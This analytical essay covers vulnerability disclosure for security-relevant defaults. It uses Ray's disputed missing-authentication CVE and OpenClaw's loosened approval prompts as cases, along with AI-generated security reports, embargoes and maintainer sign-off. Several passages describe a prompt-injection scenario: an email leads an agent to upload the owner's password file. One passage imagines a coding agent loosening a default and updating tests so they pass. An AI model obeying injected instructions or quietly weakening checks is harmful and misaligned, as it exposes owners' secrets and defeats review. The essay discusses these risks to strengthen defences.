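In November 2023, security researchers published five CVEs for Ray. Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray, fixed four but would not call the fifth, missing authentication, a vulnerability "or even a bug". Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) argues that Ray is meant to run code on request and that the security boundary is outside the cluster. On this view, anyone who can reach the dashboard is already allowed to run code, so the lack of a password gives them no extra access. Anyscale also feared that users would rely too much on built-in authentication and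 neglect network security. It accepted that "reasonable minds can differ" and promised to add authentication as a feature.

The fifth entry, CVE-2023-48022, therefore had a severity score of 9.8 out of 10 and a tag marking it as disputed.

In March 2024, Oligo Security, which sells protection for running software, reported that attackers had been using the flaw in Ray for at least seven months and had compromised thousands of servers. The attackers installed cryptocurrency miners and could read database passwords and keys to other services. The earliest attack Oligo found was from 5 September 2023, before the CVE was published. Attackers didn't need information from the CVE because they could use Ray's ordinary job interface.

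Oligo replied to the maintainers that people deploy software as it ships, regardless of the documentation. Experts it spoke to did not know the job interface existed. According to Oligo, Ray's Kubernetes guide encouraged people to open the dashboard on all network interfaces. Many scanners did not flag the CVE because it was tagged as disputed, so some security teams never learned of the risk.

Anyscale was right that legitimate users gained nothing from the missing check. But its argument assumed that only legitimate users could get inside the boundary, and Ray's guide was apparently helping to open it. The concern that authentication would create false confidence is also reasonable, but it is a better reason to add a warning than to leave authentication out. Ray's documentation now warns that tokens don't protect against eavesdropping on an unencrypted connection.

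*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) described a second campaign, in which attackers used Ray's scheduling feature to spread from one machine to the rest of a cluster. The main vulnerability databases had listed the flaw by then, but no fixed version was available. OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), last modified in October 2026, still marks the flaw as disputed and names only versions 2.6.3 and 2.8.0 as affected. A scanner that matches version numbers against this entry would miss later versions before 2.52, which also lacked authentication.

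### A second CVE, and what Ray changed

Ray 2.52.0, released on 26 November 2025, added token authentication, which uses a secret shared by every machine in the cluster. Owners had to turn it on, but Saglam (2025) promised in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* that a later release would enable it by default.

The security company VulnCheck published a new CVE on the day of the release, because the new protection was off by default. GitHub Advisory Database's *Ray's New Token Authentication is Disabled By Default* (2025) rated the problem critical and classified it under CWE-1188. VulnCheck withdrew the CVE on 2 December, after MITRE asked it to under the CVE Program's dispute policy. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025), the entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, the CVE was withdrawn because it "did not identify a valid vulnerability based on the vendor's product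 security model". It also conflicted with the CVE from 2023. Yet MITRE's catalogue of attackers' methods describes the missing authentication as a vulnerability that attackers exploited, in its entry on the first campaign (MITRE ATT&CK's *ShadowRay*).

The withdrawal predates the current rules, which are not retroactive. Under the new rules, the outcome would be less certain. The default allowed direct exploitation, and Oligo's conversations suggest that in early 2024 it was documented but not widely known. By late 2025, the attacks had made it much better known, which strengthens the case for refusing a CVE. Oddly, the exception makes it easier to argue that an unsafe default isn't a vulnerability as the default becomes more notorious.

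A different flaw, CVE-2025-62593, showed the limits of relying on a network boundary. Ray tried to stop web pages from sending it jobs by rejecting requests labeled as coming from a browser, but a malicious page in Firefox or Safari could change that label. The attacker could combine this with a trick that makes the browser treat the attacker's site and the developer's own machine as the same site. If a developer running Ray on a laptop opened such a page, the attacker could run commands on the laptop.

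Anyscale accepted this flaw as a vulnerability and fixed it in 2.52.0. On 17 August 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. Saglam (2026), in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, noted that a token would also have stopped the attack, but that tokens were still opt-in. As with the disputed CVE, an outsider could run commands through Ray. This one counted as a flaw because Ray had a check meant to keep browsers out, and the attack got past it.

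Ray has since begun to turn authentication on by default, according to Ray's documentation and its documentation for version 2.61.

| Ray version | A script starts its own local cluster | Someone starts a cluster with `ray start --head` |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2.52 | No authentication available | No authentication available |
| From 2.52 | Off unless the owner turns it on | Off unless the owner turns it on |
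| From 2.59 | On, with an automatic token | On if a token exists; otherwise Ray starts with a warning |
| From 2.61 | On, with an automatic token | On; Ray refuses to start without a token |

Remote clusters with several machines get the new default only in 2.61. Owners can still opt out, but they must do so on every machine and client. A mismatch blocks the connection instead of silently turning authentication off. The first change of default came almost three years after Anyscale disputed the CVE.

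### What OpenClaw's policy excludes

OpenClaw's security policy rests on an idea similar to Anyscale's. It assumes one trusted operator for each Gateway, and a report generally counts only if someone gets past a boundary that the project promised to hold. An undated revision of the policy from OpenClaw excludes, among other things:

- exposure of the Gateway to the public internet;
- prompt injection that doesn't get past authentication, tool policy, the sandbox or approvals;
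- reports whose only complaint is that an option named `dangerous` or `dangerously` weakens a default after the operator has turned it on;
- reports whose only complaint is that commands run on the host when the sandbox is off.

The policy's exclusions settle many arguments quickly. If two colleagues share a Gateway and one can read the other's conversations, the policy treats that as expected behaviour. An owner who turns on `dangerouslyDisableDeviceAuth` can see from the setting's name that it is dangerous, and the CVE rules also exclude well-documented changes made by an authorised user. Clear exclusions save maintainers time when automated scanners send them many weak reports.

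The exclusion for public exposure is harder to defend when the owner did not choose the exposure. OpenClaw's Docker setup can expose a rented server's login page by default, and the CVE rules let an authority consider whether that default is surprising.

The exclusion for commands on the host seems to be a later addition, since a shorter and apparently earlier revision from OpenClaw doesn't include it. The longer version explains that the sandbox is off by default and calls the result "documented default behavior". The new wording did not make any installation safer, and it may only have clarified existing practice, because the maintainers may already have been closing such reports.

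### The gap for documented changes

Suppose an e-mail contains an instruction to upload the owner's password file, and the agent follows it while the sandbox is off and the tool policy allows commands. Whether this counts as a vulnerability in OpenClaw then depends on the approval prompts.

| State of the approval prompts | Vulnerability under OpenClaw's policy? |
|---|---|
| On, but a bug lets the command skip the prompt | Yes |
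| On, and the owner approves the command by mistake | No |
| Off, because the owner turned them off | No |
| Off, because an upgrade changed the default | No |

The attacker gets the file in all four cases. The policy treats the last two the same way, although the owner made a choice in only one of them.

By its own rules, a project that loosens a default and documents the change has not created a vulnerability. It may even have fewer vulnerabilities than before, because a bug that skips the approval prompt no longer matters on a machine where the prompt is off. This can happen without anyone intending it. Conversely, adding a protection can make new vulnerabilities possible, as when Ray tried to block browsers and so created a boundary that researchers could break.

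The CVE rules leave more room to call such a default a vulnerability. OpenClaw's April change was a reasonable candidate for a CVE in its first weeks, because it took effect on upgrade and owners could easily have missed it. A numbering authority might have objected that the attack isn't direct, since the attacker has to get a message to the agent and the model has to follow it. The case for a CVE is weaker after eight months of documentation, even though the agent still behaves the same way on those settings.

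A trust model is still useful. Without one, researchers could report every command an agent runs as a remote attack, and maintainers would have no agreed basis for answering. But a trust model is written to sort reports of flaws, so it is a poor test of whether owners need to know about a change.

### Who hears about a change

The label largely determines how the news travels.

| Route | Who learns of the change | Do scanners notice? |
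|---|---|---|
| Silent fix | People who study the code, including attackers | No |
| Release note | Owners who read the notes | Normally not |
| Security advisory | People who follow the project's advisories | If their database includes it |
| CVE | Users of the many tools that read the catalogue | Usually, though some skip disputed entries |

Anyone who compares two versions of an open-source project can see a fix, even if the maintainers release it silently to avoid drawing attention to the weakness. Attackers have a reason to make this comparison that most owners lack.

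A CVE is much easier for owners to find. Under the CVE Program's rules, a record must identify an affected product and link to at least one public source, and it should name the fixed versions. The authority that assigns CVE numbers should assign one even if no fix exists, and it must publish the record within 72 hours of making the number public.

Misskey, an open-source server for social networks, shows how an unsafe default can be handled as a vulnerability. Version 2025.9.1 added a setting, `trustProxy`, to stop people from evading request limits by forging their network address. But the setting's default was insecure, so the attack still worked on servers whose owners hadn't changed it. The developers switched the default to `false` in version 2025.12.0-alpha.2. The entry in the vulnerability database run by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer security response centre, lists the affected versions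 and a one-line workaround. It also includes a request that owners who use a trusted proxy check their setting, because the safer default may not suit them.

### Embargoes and the rumour of a bug

People who find a vulnerability often report it privately and agree to an embargo, which means keeping it secret while the maintainers prepare a fix. The CVE Program doesn't require an embargo. An embargo relies on attackers not finding the flaw independently in the meantime, and on a hint not being enough to lead them to it.

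Anil Madhavapeddy (2026), a computer scientist who has responded to several security problems in open-source software, challenged the second assumption on 23 August. He wrote that AI agents can now build an exploit "just on the *rumour* of a bug", so knowing that a bug exists matters more than seeing the fix. If an attacker hears that a component has a serious flaw, an agent can search the component's public code and test one idea after another. An unexplained emergency release or a careless message could therefore defeat an embargo. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports that he called for faster patching and release processes.

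He argues from experience with a few incidents, and the evidence from Ray is mixed. Lumelsky and Elbaz concluded from the style of the attackers' code that a language model had probably written some of it. The attackers also revised failed attempts after reading Ray's error messages. This supports the claim that AI speeds up attacks, but the flaw the attackers used had been public for two years.

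The browser flaw in Ray is a better test of secrecy. Researchers reported it privately, and Anyscale published the details on the day it released the fix. CISA listed the flaw as exploited almost nine months later, when the people still at risk were those who had not upgraded. The first attacks may have come well before the listing, and today's agents are more capable than those of November 2025. Still, Saglam's account contains no evidence that the embargo failed, and slow upgrades were the larger problem.

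There is often little to keep secret about an unsafe default, because the value is in the public code and usually in the documentation. An attacker doesn't need an agent to discover that a program accepts jobs without a password. Owners can often protect themselves before a new release by setting a safer value by hand. When they can, the project should publish that safer value at once, even though attackers will also see the notice. An embargo makes more sense if no safe setting exists, as with Ray before 2.52, or if a bug makes the safe setting ineffective.

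### A stricter default that fixes a flaw

If the old default let an attacker do something that owners had good reason to think was impossible, the project should publish an advisory and request a CVE when it changes the default. The advisory should include a setting that people can apply before they upgrade, as Misskey's entry does. If the new default applies only to new installs, the advisory also has to tell owners which configuration line to change, because a scanner may report an upgraded machine as fixed while the old value is still in force.

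If a maker changes a default to address a vulnerability, CVE numbering authorities should accept that the old default was a vulnerability. This gives makers who don't want a CVE some incentive to describe the same change as hardening or a new feature. Ray presents its move to token authentication as a rollout, and the OSV entry still lists no fixed version. Anyone who relies on that entry won't learn that version 2.61 requires authentication by default.

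However, many stricter defaults don't fix a flaw. When OpenClaw gave new agents the `messaging` profile in March, it reduced what they could do but did not repair a broken protection. A release note was the right place for that change, because a CVE would have prompted existing owners to upgrade, and upgrading would not have changed their profile.

### A looser default that fixes nothing

A CVE is a poor way to disclose that a project has loosened a default. The maintainers intend to keep the new value, so there is no fixed version to recommend, and scanners would flag every later release. Owners who wanted the new behaviour would keep getting warnings, and some would learn to ignore the scanner. The maintainers would also probably dispute the CVE, which might lead some scanners to hide it from the owners who needed it.

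A release note alone is too easy to miss. The CVE rules recommend disclosing a vulnerability if it "requires action or risk assessment by parties other than the CNA or Supplier". That test is useful here because turning off approval prompts for everyone who left the setting blank requires owners to assess a risk, whether or not anyone calls the change a vulnerability.

Such a change therefore needs a notice that gives the practical information found in an advisory without claiming that the software is broken. For OpenClaw's April change, it could have read: "From version 2026.4.2, agents run commands on this machine without asking, unless you have set a stricter policy. To keep approval prompts, set the policy to `allowlist` and prompts to `on-miss` before you upgrade." The updater could show this before installing the release, and the security audit command could repeat it on machines where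 the settings are still blank. Existing scanners would probably not pick up the notice unless their makers added support for it.

The project also has no reason to keep a looser default secret or to release it in a hurry. Before the release, no machine has the new value, so an early announcement gives attackers nothing to exploit. Although maintainers may have only hours to fix a vulnerability, they can give owners weeks of notice before removing a protection.

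## Can fast-moving agent projects afford these mechanisms?

It takes planning to write proposals, stage rollouts and give owners weeks of notice before removing a protection. Kubernetes has a release team for this work, and Fedora has an elected committee. OpenClaw began as a weekend project in November 2025, and by spring its maintainers were dealing with about twelve security reports a day, on top of thousands of proposed code changes.

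### OpenClaw's workload

By its own count, OpenClaw received 1,309 security reports through GitHub between 10 January and 30 April 2026, an average of 11.8 a day. The maintainers published 535 as advisories and closed 746 as invalid, which left 28 apparently undecided.

Severity ratings were little help in sorting the reports, because most of those rated critical were false alarms. The maintainers published only 14 of the 109 reports rated critical (13%), compared with 43% of the rest.

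The hours this took depend on the time per report, for which there are two published figures. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a data transfer tool installed on billions of devices. His slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), put the work at "hours to days per issue". They also quote a much lower figure from the company Contrast Security, 30 minutes per finding.

| Assumed time per report | Hours a day for OpenClaw | Full-time jobs (40 hours a week) |
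|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 5.9 | 1 |
| Two hours | 24 | 4 |
| 30 minutes if invalid, eight hours if published | 42 | 7 |

The last row is probably the most realistic. A maintainer can reject "the agent runs commands, therefore RCE" (remote code execution) in minutes by pointing to the trust model, but has to reproduce, fix and write up a real flaw. Eight hours is a guess based on curl's experience, and OpenClaw's maintainers may work faster. Steinberger wrote that reports had dropped significantly by the end of April, but he didn't give a newer rate.

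Code also arrives quickly. OpenClaw's repository had more than 80,000 commits by 26 August, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026). That averages 270 to 300 a day since November. curl merges about ten a day, according to Stenberg's *curl performance* (2026). Commits vary in size, but nobody could read OpenClaw's commits the way curl's maintainers read theirs.

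OpenClaw's maintainers told GitHub that some contributors had hundreds of pull requests open at once, generated by automated "software factories" that searched the project for issues to fix. Steinberger calls these pull requests "prompt requests". OpenClaw also displayed badges showing how many changes each contributor had merged, and the maintainers treated a high number as a sign of trust, so other people copied existing pull requests to raise their count. A project that reviewed changes to defaults less strictly for contributors with a long record would therefore have been easy to fool.

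The maintainers now look for better evidence, such as screenshots of tests and transcripts of the contributor's conversation with a coding agent. They often rewrite a promising change themselves instead of sending it back. This is generous to newcomers, many of whom are not developers, but it adds to the maintainers' work.

OpenClaw seems to release less often now than it did in spring. Bug reports from late April mention versions 2026.4.23 and 2026.4.24, which suggests releases on consecutive days. The autumn versions include 2026.9.1, 2026.9.2 and OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* (2026), so there may now be only a few stable releases a month. These releases are large, though, and version 2026.9.2 alone covered 1,245 merged pull requests.

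### People, partners and automated triage

Steinberger used to make every release alone. By the end of April, a second employee of the OpenClaw Foundation shared the work. Most of the other maintainers had day jobs. The project had unusually strong outside help. Tencent supplied full-time maintainers for security and stability, NVIDIA contributed engineering time, and OpenAI provided use of its models and a tool for finding flaws. Blacksmith supplied computers for automated tests.

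Trail of Bits later audited the code as part of an OpenAI programme. It confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, two of high severity and none critical, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026). The fixes went into version 2026.8.1 and 2026.7.33, a long-term support (LTS) release. LTS releases normally receive fixes but not new features. If OpenClaw also kept defaults unchanged on its LTS line, owners could get security updates without accepting a looser default.

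Much of the sorting is automatic. ClawSweeper, an AI tool, reviews issues and pull requests. OpenClaw's *ClawSweeper Dashboard* (2026) shows that on 1 May it had reviewed 7,634 items in the previous week and had 7,685 open items on record. Another part of the tool groups related problems and tries to repair them. It marked 42 of its 371 groups (11%) as needing a person. Many of its attempted fixes failed or were blocked, and it had completed only 23 merges, so it had not solved all of the other 89%. The dashboard does not measure how often ClawSweeper's judgements were right.

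According to a copy of ClawSweeper's instructions on skills.cat, its AI workers cannot change the repository. Ordinary scripts post comments and carry out merges, and merging is off by default. A pull request with hidden instructions might mislead the AI reviewer, but the reviewer could not merge it directly.

OpenClaw has separate instructions for security reports, *Security Triage*. A triager may close a report only if it is a duplicate, is wrong about the released software, is out of scope, or describes a flaw that the developers fixed before it reached any release. A fix in the main branch is not enough if the latest release still has the flaw.

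These rules make triage faster and more consistent, but they also filter out complaints about permissive defaults, which OpenClaw's policy mostly puts out of scope. If fifty people reported that commands run without a prompt, maintainers could correctly close all fifty reports without learning how many owners find the default surprising. The triage tool could label each closed report with the setting it concerns, which would give maintainers a rough count of surprised users with little extra work.

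### Why good reports can be worse

For years curl ran a bug bounty, paying people who found vulnerabilities. By late 2025 its maintainers were receiving many AI-written reports about problems that didn't exist. According to LWN, Stenberg tried several remedies before ending the bounty at the end of January 2026. A form required reporters to say whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. Public shaming helped somewhat, but bans failed because anyone could open a new account.

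The false reports then mostly stopped, but the total kept rising. By May curl was getting more than one report a day, twice the 2025 rate, and the reports were long, detailed and usually worth reading. In *The pressure*, Stenberg (2026) described spending nearly every day on them, in working weeks that were already about 50 hours long. A good report takes longer than a bad one because someone has to check the claim, write a patch, find when the bug appeared and draft an advisory.

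In June, Stenberg apologised to curl's mailing list for leaving proposed changes unmerged while security reports kept him from reviewing them (*Daniel's week*, June 5, 2026). An agent project under the same pressure has less time to review changes to its defaults, although careful review could prevent some later reports.

Other projects have similar problems. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a Linux Foundation survey of 234 open-source contributors and maintainers. People who run projects with more than 50 contributors estimated that almost a third of incoming changes were low-quality or AI-generated, compared with about a quarter across all projects. These estimates probably overstate the share of bad code, because the question also counted AI-written code that may be fine. Maintainers of large projects named burnout as their main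 worry. Three in four maintainers already use AI to help vet contributions, but about a quarter have no check for AI-assisted code.

Finding flaws also now costs much less than checking and fixing them. Stenberg quotes an example from Contrast Security in which an AI scan of one large business program cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at 30 minutes each cost $128,000, excluding repairs. Trail of Bits, whose engineers help projects write patches, lists 2,036 potential bugs in 70 codebases, and 466 of them (23%) have a merged fix.

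Some finders now do more of the checking themselves, which helps maintainers more than another scanner would. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft in which staff reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects.

Projects are also getting funding, though not much each. Seven AI companies gave $12.5 million in March to help maintainers cope with AI-generated reports, according to Machine Herald (2026), a news site written by AI. GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund, which OpenClaw joined, pays each project $10,000 over a year and provides training, according to GitHub's *What 50 open source projects taught us about security*. Contrast Security's example implies a labour cost of about $72 an hour, so $10,000 would pay for 139 hours of triage. If each report takes 30 minutes, that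 would cover a little over three weeks of OpenClaw's spring reports.

### The cost of governing defaults

New procedures for changing security-relevant defaults would take much less time than triaging reports, because reports arrive every day and these defaults change only occasionally. OpenClaw made at least eight notable changes of this kind between versions 2026.3.2 and 2026.9.2, a little over one a month. Even if the real number were four times as high, or about five a month, and each change took a full working day to write up, test and announce, the work would take 40 hours a month. That is less than a quarter of the time that triage would take at 30 minutes per report.

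Lack of time is therefore a poor explanation for how OpenClaw announced the end of approval prompts in April. Adding a two-sentence warning to the release notes would have taken less time than closing one invalid report.

Finding these changes among all the others takes the most time. If a maintainer spent five minutes checking whether each of the 1,245 pull requests in version 2026.9.2 affected a default, the search would take 104 hours. A script can compare the default values before and after each pull request and flag only those that differ. If it flagged 2% of the pull requests, a maintainer would have 25 to read, which would take about two hours. The script would miss changes in what a value does, such as the wider authority OpenClaw gave its automated reviewer, so an AI reviewer could look for those as a second check.

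### Which mechanisms fit

The table applies each mechanism to a project of OpenClaw's size that releases at least every few weeks. The times are rough estimates.

| Mechanism | Maintainers' work per change | Needs slow releases? | What a machine can do | What a light version loses | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written proposal | An hour for one page; days or weeks for a full one | No | Draft it and list the affected settings | Objections from people with unusual installations | Good, as one page |
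| Committee vote | Several people's time, and a wait | No, but the change must wait | Collect comments and votes | Judgement from outside the core team | Poor |
| Staged switch | Testing both behaviours until the old one goes | No, if each stage lasts a set number of days | Run the tests with both values | Time for rare problems to appear | Good for restrictions |
| Advance notice | Less than an hour | No, if the notice period is in days | Show it to the owners affected | Time to prepare | Good |
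| Version-tied default | Supporting old values for years | Easier with few versions | Save old values on upgrade | Automatic adoption of later restrictions | Good in a light form |
| Drift check | Minutes, after some days of setup | No | Nearly all of it | Little, if people read the differences | Very good |
| External audit | Weeks of specialists' time, for the whole project | Partly, because findings age | Repeat scans between audits | Independent judgement of the design | Occasional |

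**Written proposals** take little time if they are short. One page could cover the old and new values, what happens to existing owners on upgrade, and how to undo the change. An AI tool could draft most of this from the code. A maintainer should still write the reason, because a model can produce a convincing one for almost any change. Kubernetes' long proposals draw objections such as the reviewer's warning about incompatible applications under seccomp, and a single page open for two days will draw fewer.

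**Committee votes** fit OpenClaw badly because it has few people whose job is to take part. Volunteers with day jobs in several time zones could easily take a week to answer, and a vote by the same few maintainers who wrote the change adds little. Fedora's committee is valuable because contributors across the distribution elect it. OpenClaw could hold elections, but automated accounts that copy pull requests to gain credibility would make it hard to decide who may vote.

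**Staged switches** in a project that releases daily should have stages of a fixed length, for instance two weeks in beta versions before a change reaches everyone. Kubernetes counts stages in releases, but its releases are months apart. Under the same rule, a project with daily releases could go from alpha to stable in three days. OpenClaw already publishes beta versions, and two weeks with the `messaging` default in beta would probably have brought in the complaints that followed in March. Staging is much less useful for a change that loosens a default, because beta testers are unlikely to notice a missing prompt.

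**Advance notice** works in a fast project if owners can see it without reading the release notes. An owner who upgrades once a month may skip five or ten versions and never read the notes that contain the warning. The updater can check which version the owner is leaving and which settings are unset, then show every notice that applies, as n8n's migration report does for workflows. OpenClaw would have to build this once, and each later notice would then need only a short text.

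**Version-tied defaults** take a lot of work to maintain if every release has its own set. A project could instead tie its defaults to a date, revise them twice a year and support each set for two years, so it would maintain four or five sets at a time. The light version, in which the updater writes the old value into existing configurations and labels it, takes much less work.

**Drift checks** offer the most benefit for the effort. OpenClaw already has one for its configuration schema, but would have to extend it to cover the values that setup writes, the Docker file and fallbacks elsewhere in the code. The simplest way is to install each version in an empty container by every supported method and record the resulting settings. An automated job could do this for each pull request.

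**External audits** cover a version that owners may soon replace. Trail of Bits' fixes for OpenClaw shipped in version 2026.8.1, and another large release followed the next month. Repeated AI scans can cover some of the new code, but they are weaker on design because a scanner that works from the project's trust model will not flag a documented default, however risky it is. The recurring problems in the OpenClaw audit were permissions that did not carry over between steps and checks that examined one resource while the agent used another. An auditor asked to review the defaults would also have to consider whether a typical owner understands what the agent may do.

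### When delay does harm

A slow procedure can leave users exposed, because every machine keeps the weaker default while maintainers discuss a stricter one. This happened with seccomp on Kubernetes clusters and with Python isolation on n8n servers. According to InfoQ, attackers now need less time to exploit a flaw after its disclosure, so the risk from delay is growing. Fast releases shorten this exposure, and a project that gave them up to imitate Kubernetes might make its users less safe.

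curl handled this with an exception. It had planned version 8.23.0 for the end of October 2026. After a report of one serious flaw, the maintainers moved the release to 14 October and included fixes for 21 lesser vulnerabilities, as Stenberg explained in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026). Its previous cycle had lasted 70 days. An agent project can do the same for defaults by letting a restriction that fixes a vulnerability ship at once, with the notice and any repair instructions in the same release.

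Delay does less harm when the new default is looser. If OpenClaw had waited two weeks before turning off approval prompts, owners would have answered prompts for two more weeks, and anyone who found them tiresome could have turned them off. Mistakes are also easier to correct when the new default is stricter. The maintainers replaced `messaging` within about a week, and affected owners could fix the problem by changing one setting. But restoring approval prompts would not have undone the harm if an agent had already sent a password to an attacker.

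Restrictions that don't fix a particular flaw are harder to time. OpenClaw's maintainers told GitHub that tightening limits on the agent's workspace drew complaints from users. Steinberger called balancing convenience against a safe default a "hard game". A short beta trial with a fixed end date is reasonable for such changes.

curl's experience in July 2026 might seem to show that delay is safe after all. The maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for the whole month, and Stenberg concluded in *What the bliss taught us* (2026) that it had gone fine. But he added that it was too early to know whether attackers had gained anything. curl is also a much-examined program in which serious flaws are rare, so its month off says little about a young agent that can run commands on its owner's computer.

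### Lone maintainers and backed projects

A company with paid staff can clear a backlog quickly. The maintainers of Next.js, a web framework developed by Vercel, built an agent to research old issues and closed 1,462 of them in about three weeks, according to Next.js' *How we closed 1500 GitHub issues* (2026). The agent did much of the reading, and people made the decisions. A company like this could afford everything in the table, including an audit. Independence is harder, because the people who approve a default may also be responsible for attracting users, and security prompts put users off.

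OpenClaw's foundation employs few people, but its partners supply staff, computing and audits that most volunteer projects could not afford. Some of those partners sell AI models, chips or cloud services, so they benefit when people use agents more. This gives them a reason to prefer looser defaults, but they would also suffer from a widely reported attack. Partners can also withdraw their staff if their priorities change, so any procedure that relies on those staff should be able to continue without them.

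curl has neither a parent company nor a foundation. Support contracts pay for some of its developers, but demand for them is limited. During the July pause, only paying customers could count on help, and Stenberg had thought this might persuade worried companies to sign up. None did. Membership of a foundation can bring shared resources: the Apache Software Foundation scans its projects' code with AI, helped by a donation from Anthropic, according to Apache Software Foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale*.

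A lone maintainer can't hold a vote or ask a colleague for a second opinion, but can still use a test that fails when a security-relevant default changes, a script that records the settings of a fresh installation, and an updater that keeps the old values for existing owners. The maintainer can also announce a planned loosening of a default two weeks before releasing it, which gives people outside the project a chance to object. The initial setup takes the most work, perhaps a week, and coding agents can write much of the code.

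Projects should not wait until they are large to add these checks. Censys found more than 21,000 exposed OpenClaw control panels at the end of January, when the project was less than three months old. An agent can therefore gain as many users as a major product while it still has only a hobby project's staff, and the survey of maintainers suggests that growth may bring more work than help.

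## Should a default that expands an agent's powers need explicit sign-off?

Announcing a looser default two weeks early gives outsiders a chance to object, but the maintainers can still ship it over their objections. Sign-off is stricter because a named person must record their approval before anyone can merge or release the change. OpenClaw already requires sign-off for releases and a few kinds of code change, but has no clear requirement for security-relevant defaults.

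### What OpenClaw signs off now

On 14 March 2026, OpenClaw's developers used the code owners file to give a security group ownership of sensitive paths in the repository. In the same commit, they told coding agents not to change those files unless a listed owner was involved. Neither OpenClaw's guidelines nor the commit message lists the files. The message mentions only that the developers broadened the group's coverage and narrowed its ownership of workflows (scripts that run automated jobs).

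So it is unclear whether the group owned the files that set the defaults. Those would include at least the setup program, the code that interprets a blank command policy, and the file that starts the Docker containers. Version 2026.4.2 turned off approval prompts a few weeks after the rule took effect. Either the change touched no owned file, an owner agreed to it, or the developers didn't follow the rule, and the release note doesn't show which.

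By May, OpenClaw had loosened the rule. Its *AGENTS.MD*, a file of instructions for coding agents, allowed maintenance, refactoring and tests in owned files, and required an owner's request or review only for larger changes to behaviour, product, security or ownership. A one-line change to a default is small but has a large effect, so an agent could read the instruction as either requiring an owner's involvement or not.

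According to GitHub's *About code owners*, a CODEOWNERS file on its own only makes GitHub request a review from the owners. An administrator must turn on a separate option to require their approval, and then one owner's approval is enough, even if the file lists several. A newer rule can require a set number of approvals from a particular team for particular files, according to GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026).

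OpenClaw seems either not to require review or to let some maintainers bypass it. *Security*, a page in its maintainers' handbook, says that fixes for reported vulnerabilities usually go straight to the main branch without a pull request, and the project's spring guidelines describe which checks to run before pushing to main. The handbook's reason is sound, since a pull request would show attackers the flaw before users had the fix. But a looser default could be pushed to main in the same way, and the handbook asks for vague commit messages while a vulnerability fix is rolling out.

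The rules for approving releases are firmer. In April, according to OpenClaw, Steinberger described each release as "scripted, gated and signed off". By November, according to OpenClaw's *Release process*, publication could wait for an eligible reviewer's approval, and permission to maintain the repository did not include permission to approve a release. The release lead also has to decide whether each failed test is a real obstacle or a random failure.

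These approvals establish that a release works and that its packages are genuine, but they don't cover changes to the defaults. The release process does include a comparison report and an acknowledgement for the plugin SDK, the interface that plugin developers build on. Plugin developers therefore have a safeguard against unnoticed changes, but ordinary owners do not.

OpenClaw requires approval from named people for some surprisingly narrow changes. Under its instructions for coding agents, an owner must explicitly confirm any change to the Gateway protocol's version number, and only one maintainer may change the pinned version of the Carbon library. OpenClaw's *Maintainer Handbook* lists changes that maintainers should discuss first, including new settings, changes to onboarding, and pull requests of roughly 5,000 lines or more. The March changes to the tool profile would probably have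 counted as onboarding. A new value for an existing setting, like the one in April, is on the list only if somebody recognises it as a security issue.

### Why a looser default is a special case

An owner who selects `full` has accepted the risk, at least in principle, but when an owner leaves the setting blank, someone else makes that choice without their consent. A maintainer's sign-off can't replace the owner's consent, but it can make one identifiable person responsible for having considered the owner's position, which the April release note did not do.

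The number of people affected also matters. The Censys data for 31 March listed 63,070 live hosts. If only one in ten had a blank command policy and later upgraded, the April change removed prompts on about 6,300 machines. The true number was probably larger, since scanners miss local-only installations.

Ordinary review is also biased towards noticing restrictions, and OpenClaw's written instructions contain this bias. The May instructions list what ClawSweeper should treat as a risk in a pull request, including stricter validation, removed fallbacks, new work for operators, and changes that make the program refuse when something goes wrong. A default that removes a prompt creates no work for operators and doesn't make the program refuse anything. It could still count as a change to a "config/default surface", for which ClawSweeper should report the number and direction of changes where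 practical. But the only directions listed are added, changed and removed, so the report doesn't distinguish a stricter value from a looser one.

AI-written code makes this worse, mainly because there is so much of it. If a user reports that the assistant keeps asking for permission, a coding agent's shortest fix may be to change what a blank setting means. The change is one line, the tests pass once the agent updates the expected value, and the complaint is resolved. A maintainer with hundreds of other pull requests to review could easily approve it as a usability fix.

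### Would the second person notice anything?

The most serious objection is that approvers will click "approve" without thinking. Code review has a mixed record. In a 2013 study at Microsoft, developers said the main purpose of review was finding bugs, but only a minority of the review comments examined were about bugs, and many more suggested tidier code. Code owners on GitHub mostly carry out the reviews assigned to them, and changes tend to merge faster when they are involved. This eases the worry about delay, but it doesn't show that code owners catch dangerous changes.

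An approver therefore needs a narrower question than whether the code is all right. For the April change, it could have been "Should every owner who left this setting blank lose the approval prompt?" An approver can answer that without reading much code, and Kubernetes' trial reviews suggest that an outsider can do so well.

Maintainers, like users, get approval fatigue when they see too many requests, which is a good reason to require sign-off only for changes that expand an agent's powers. A project can review the procedure after a year. If approvers have never rejected a request or asked for a correction, the procedure probably has little effect.

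Requiring a second person's approval protects much better against haste than against a determined insider. In 2024 a developer found a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool used in most Linux distributions. The contributor responsible had spent about two years gaining the trust of the maintainer, who was worn out and had handed over much of the work. A second signature from a maintainer in that position would have added little. Part of the backdoor was present only in the release files, so reviewing pull requests in the public repository would not have revealed all of it. Any check on defaults should therefore also examine the packages that users install.

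A related worry is that founders will approve their own ideas. Under OpenClaw's handbook, Steinberger controls the status of security advisories, and maintainers are asked in *Release Branches* to tag Steinberger when they want a fix in a release. A founder with that much authority could overrule an approver or appoint a more agreeable one. Sign-off would probably not have stopped the April change if Steinberger wanted it, but it would have required a written reason and a second person's name, both of which were missing from the actual entry.

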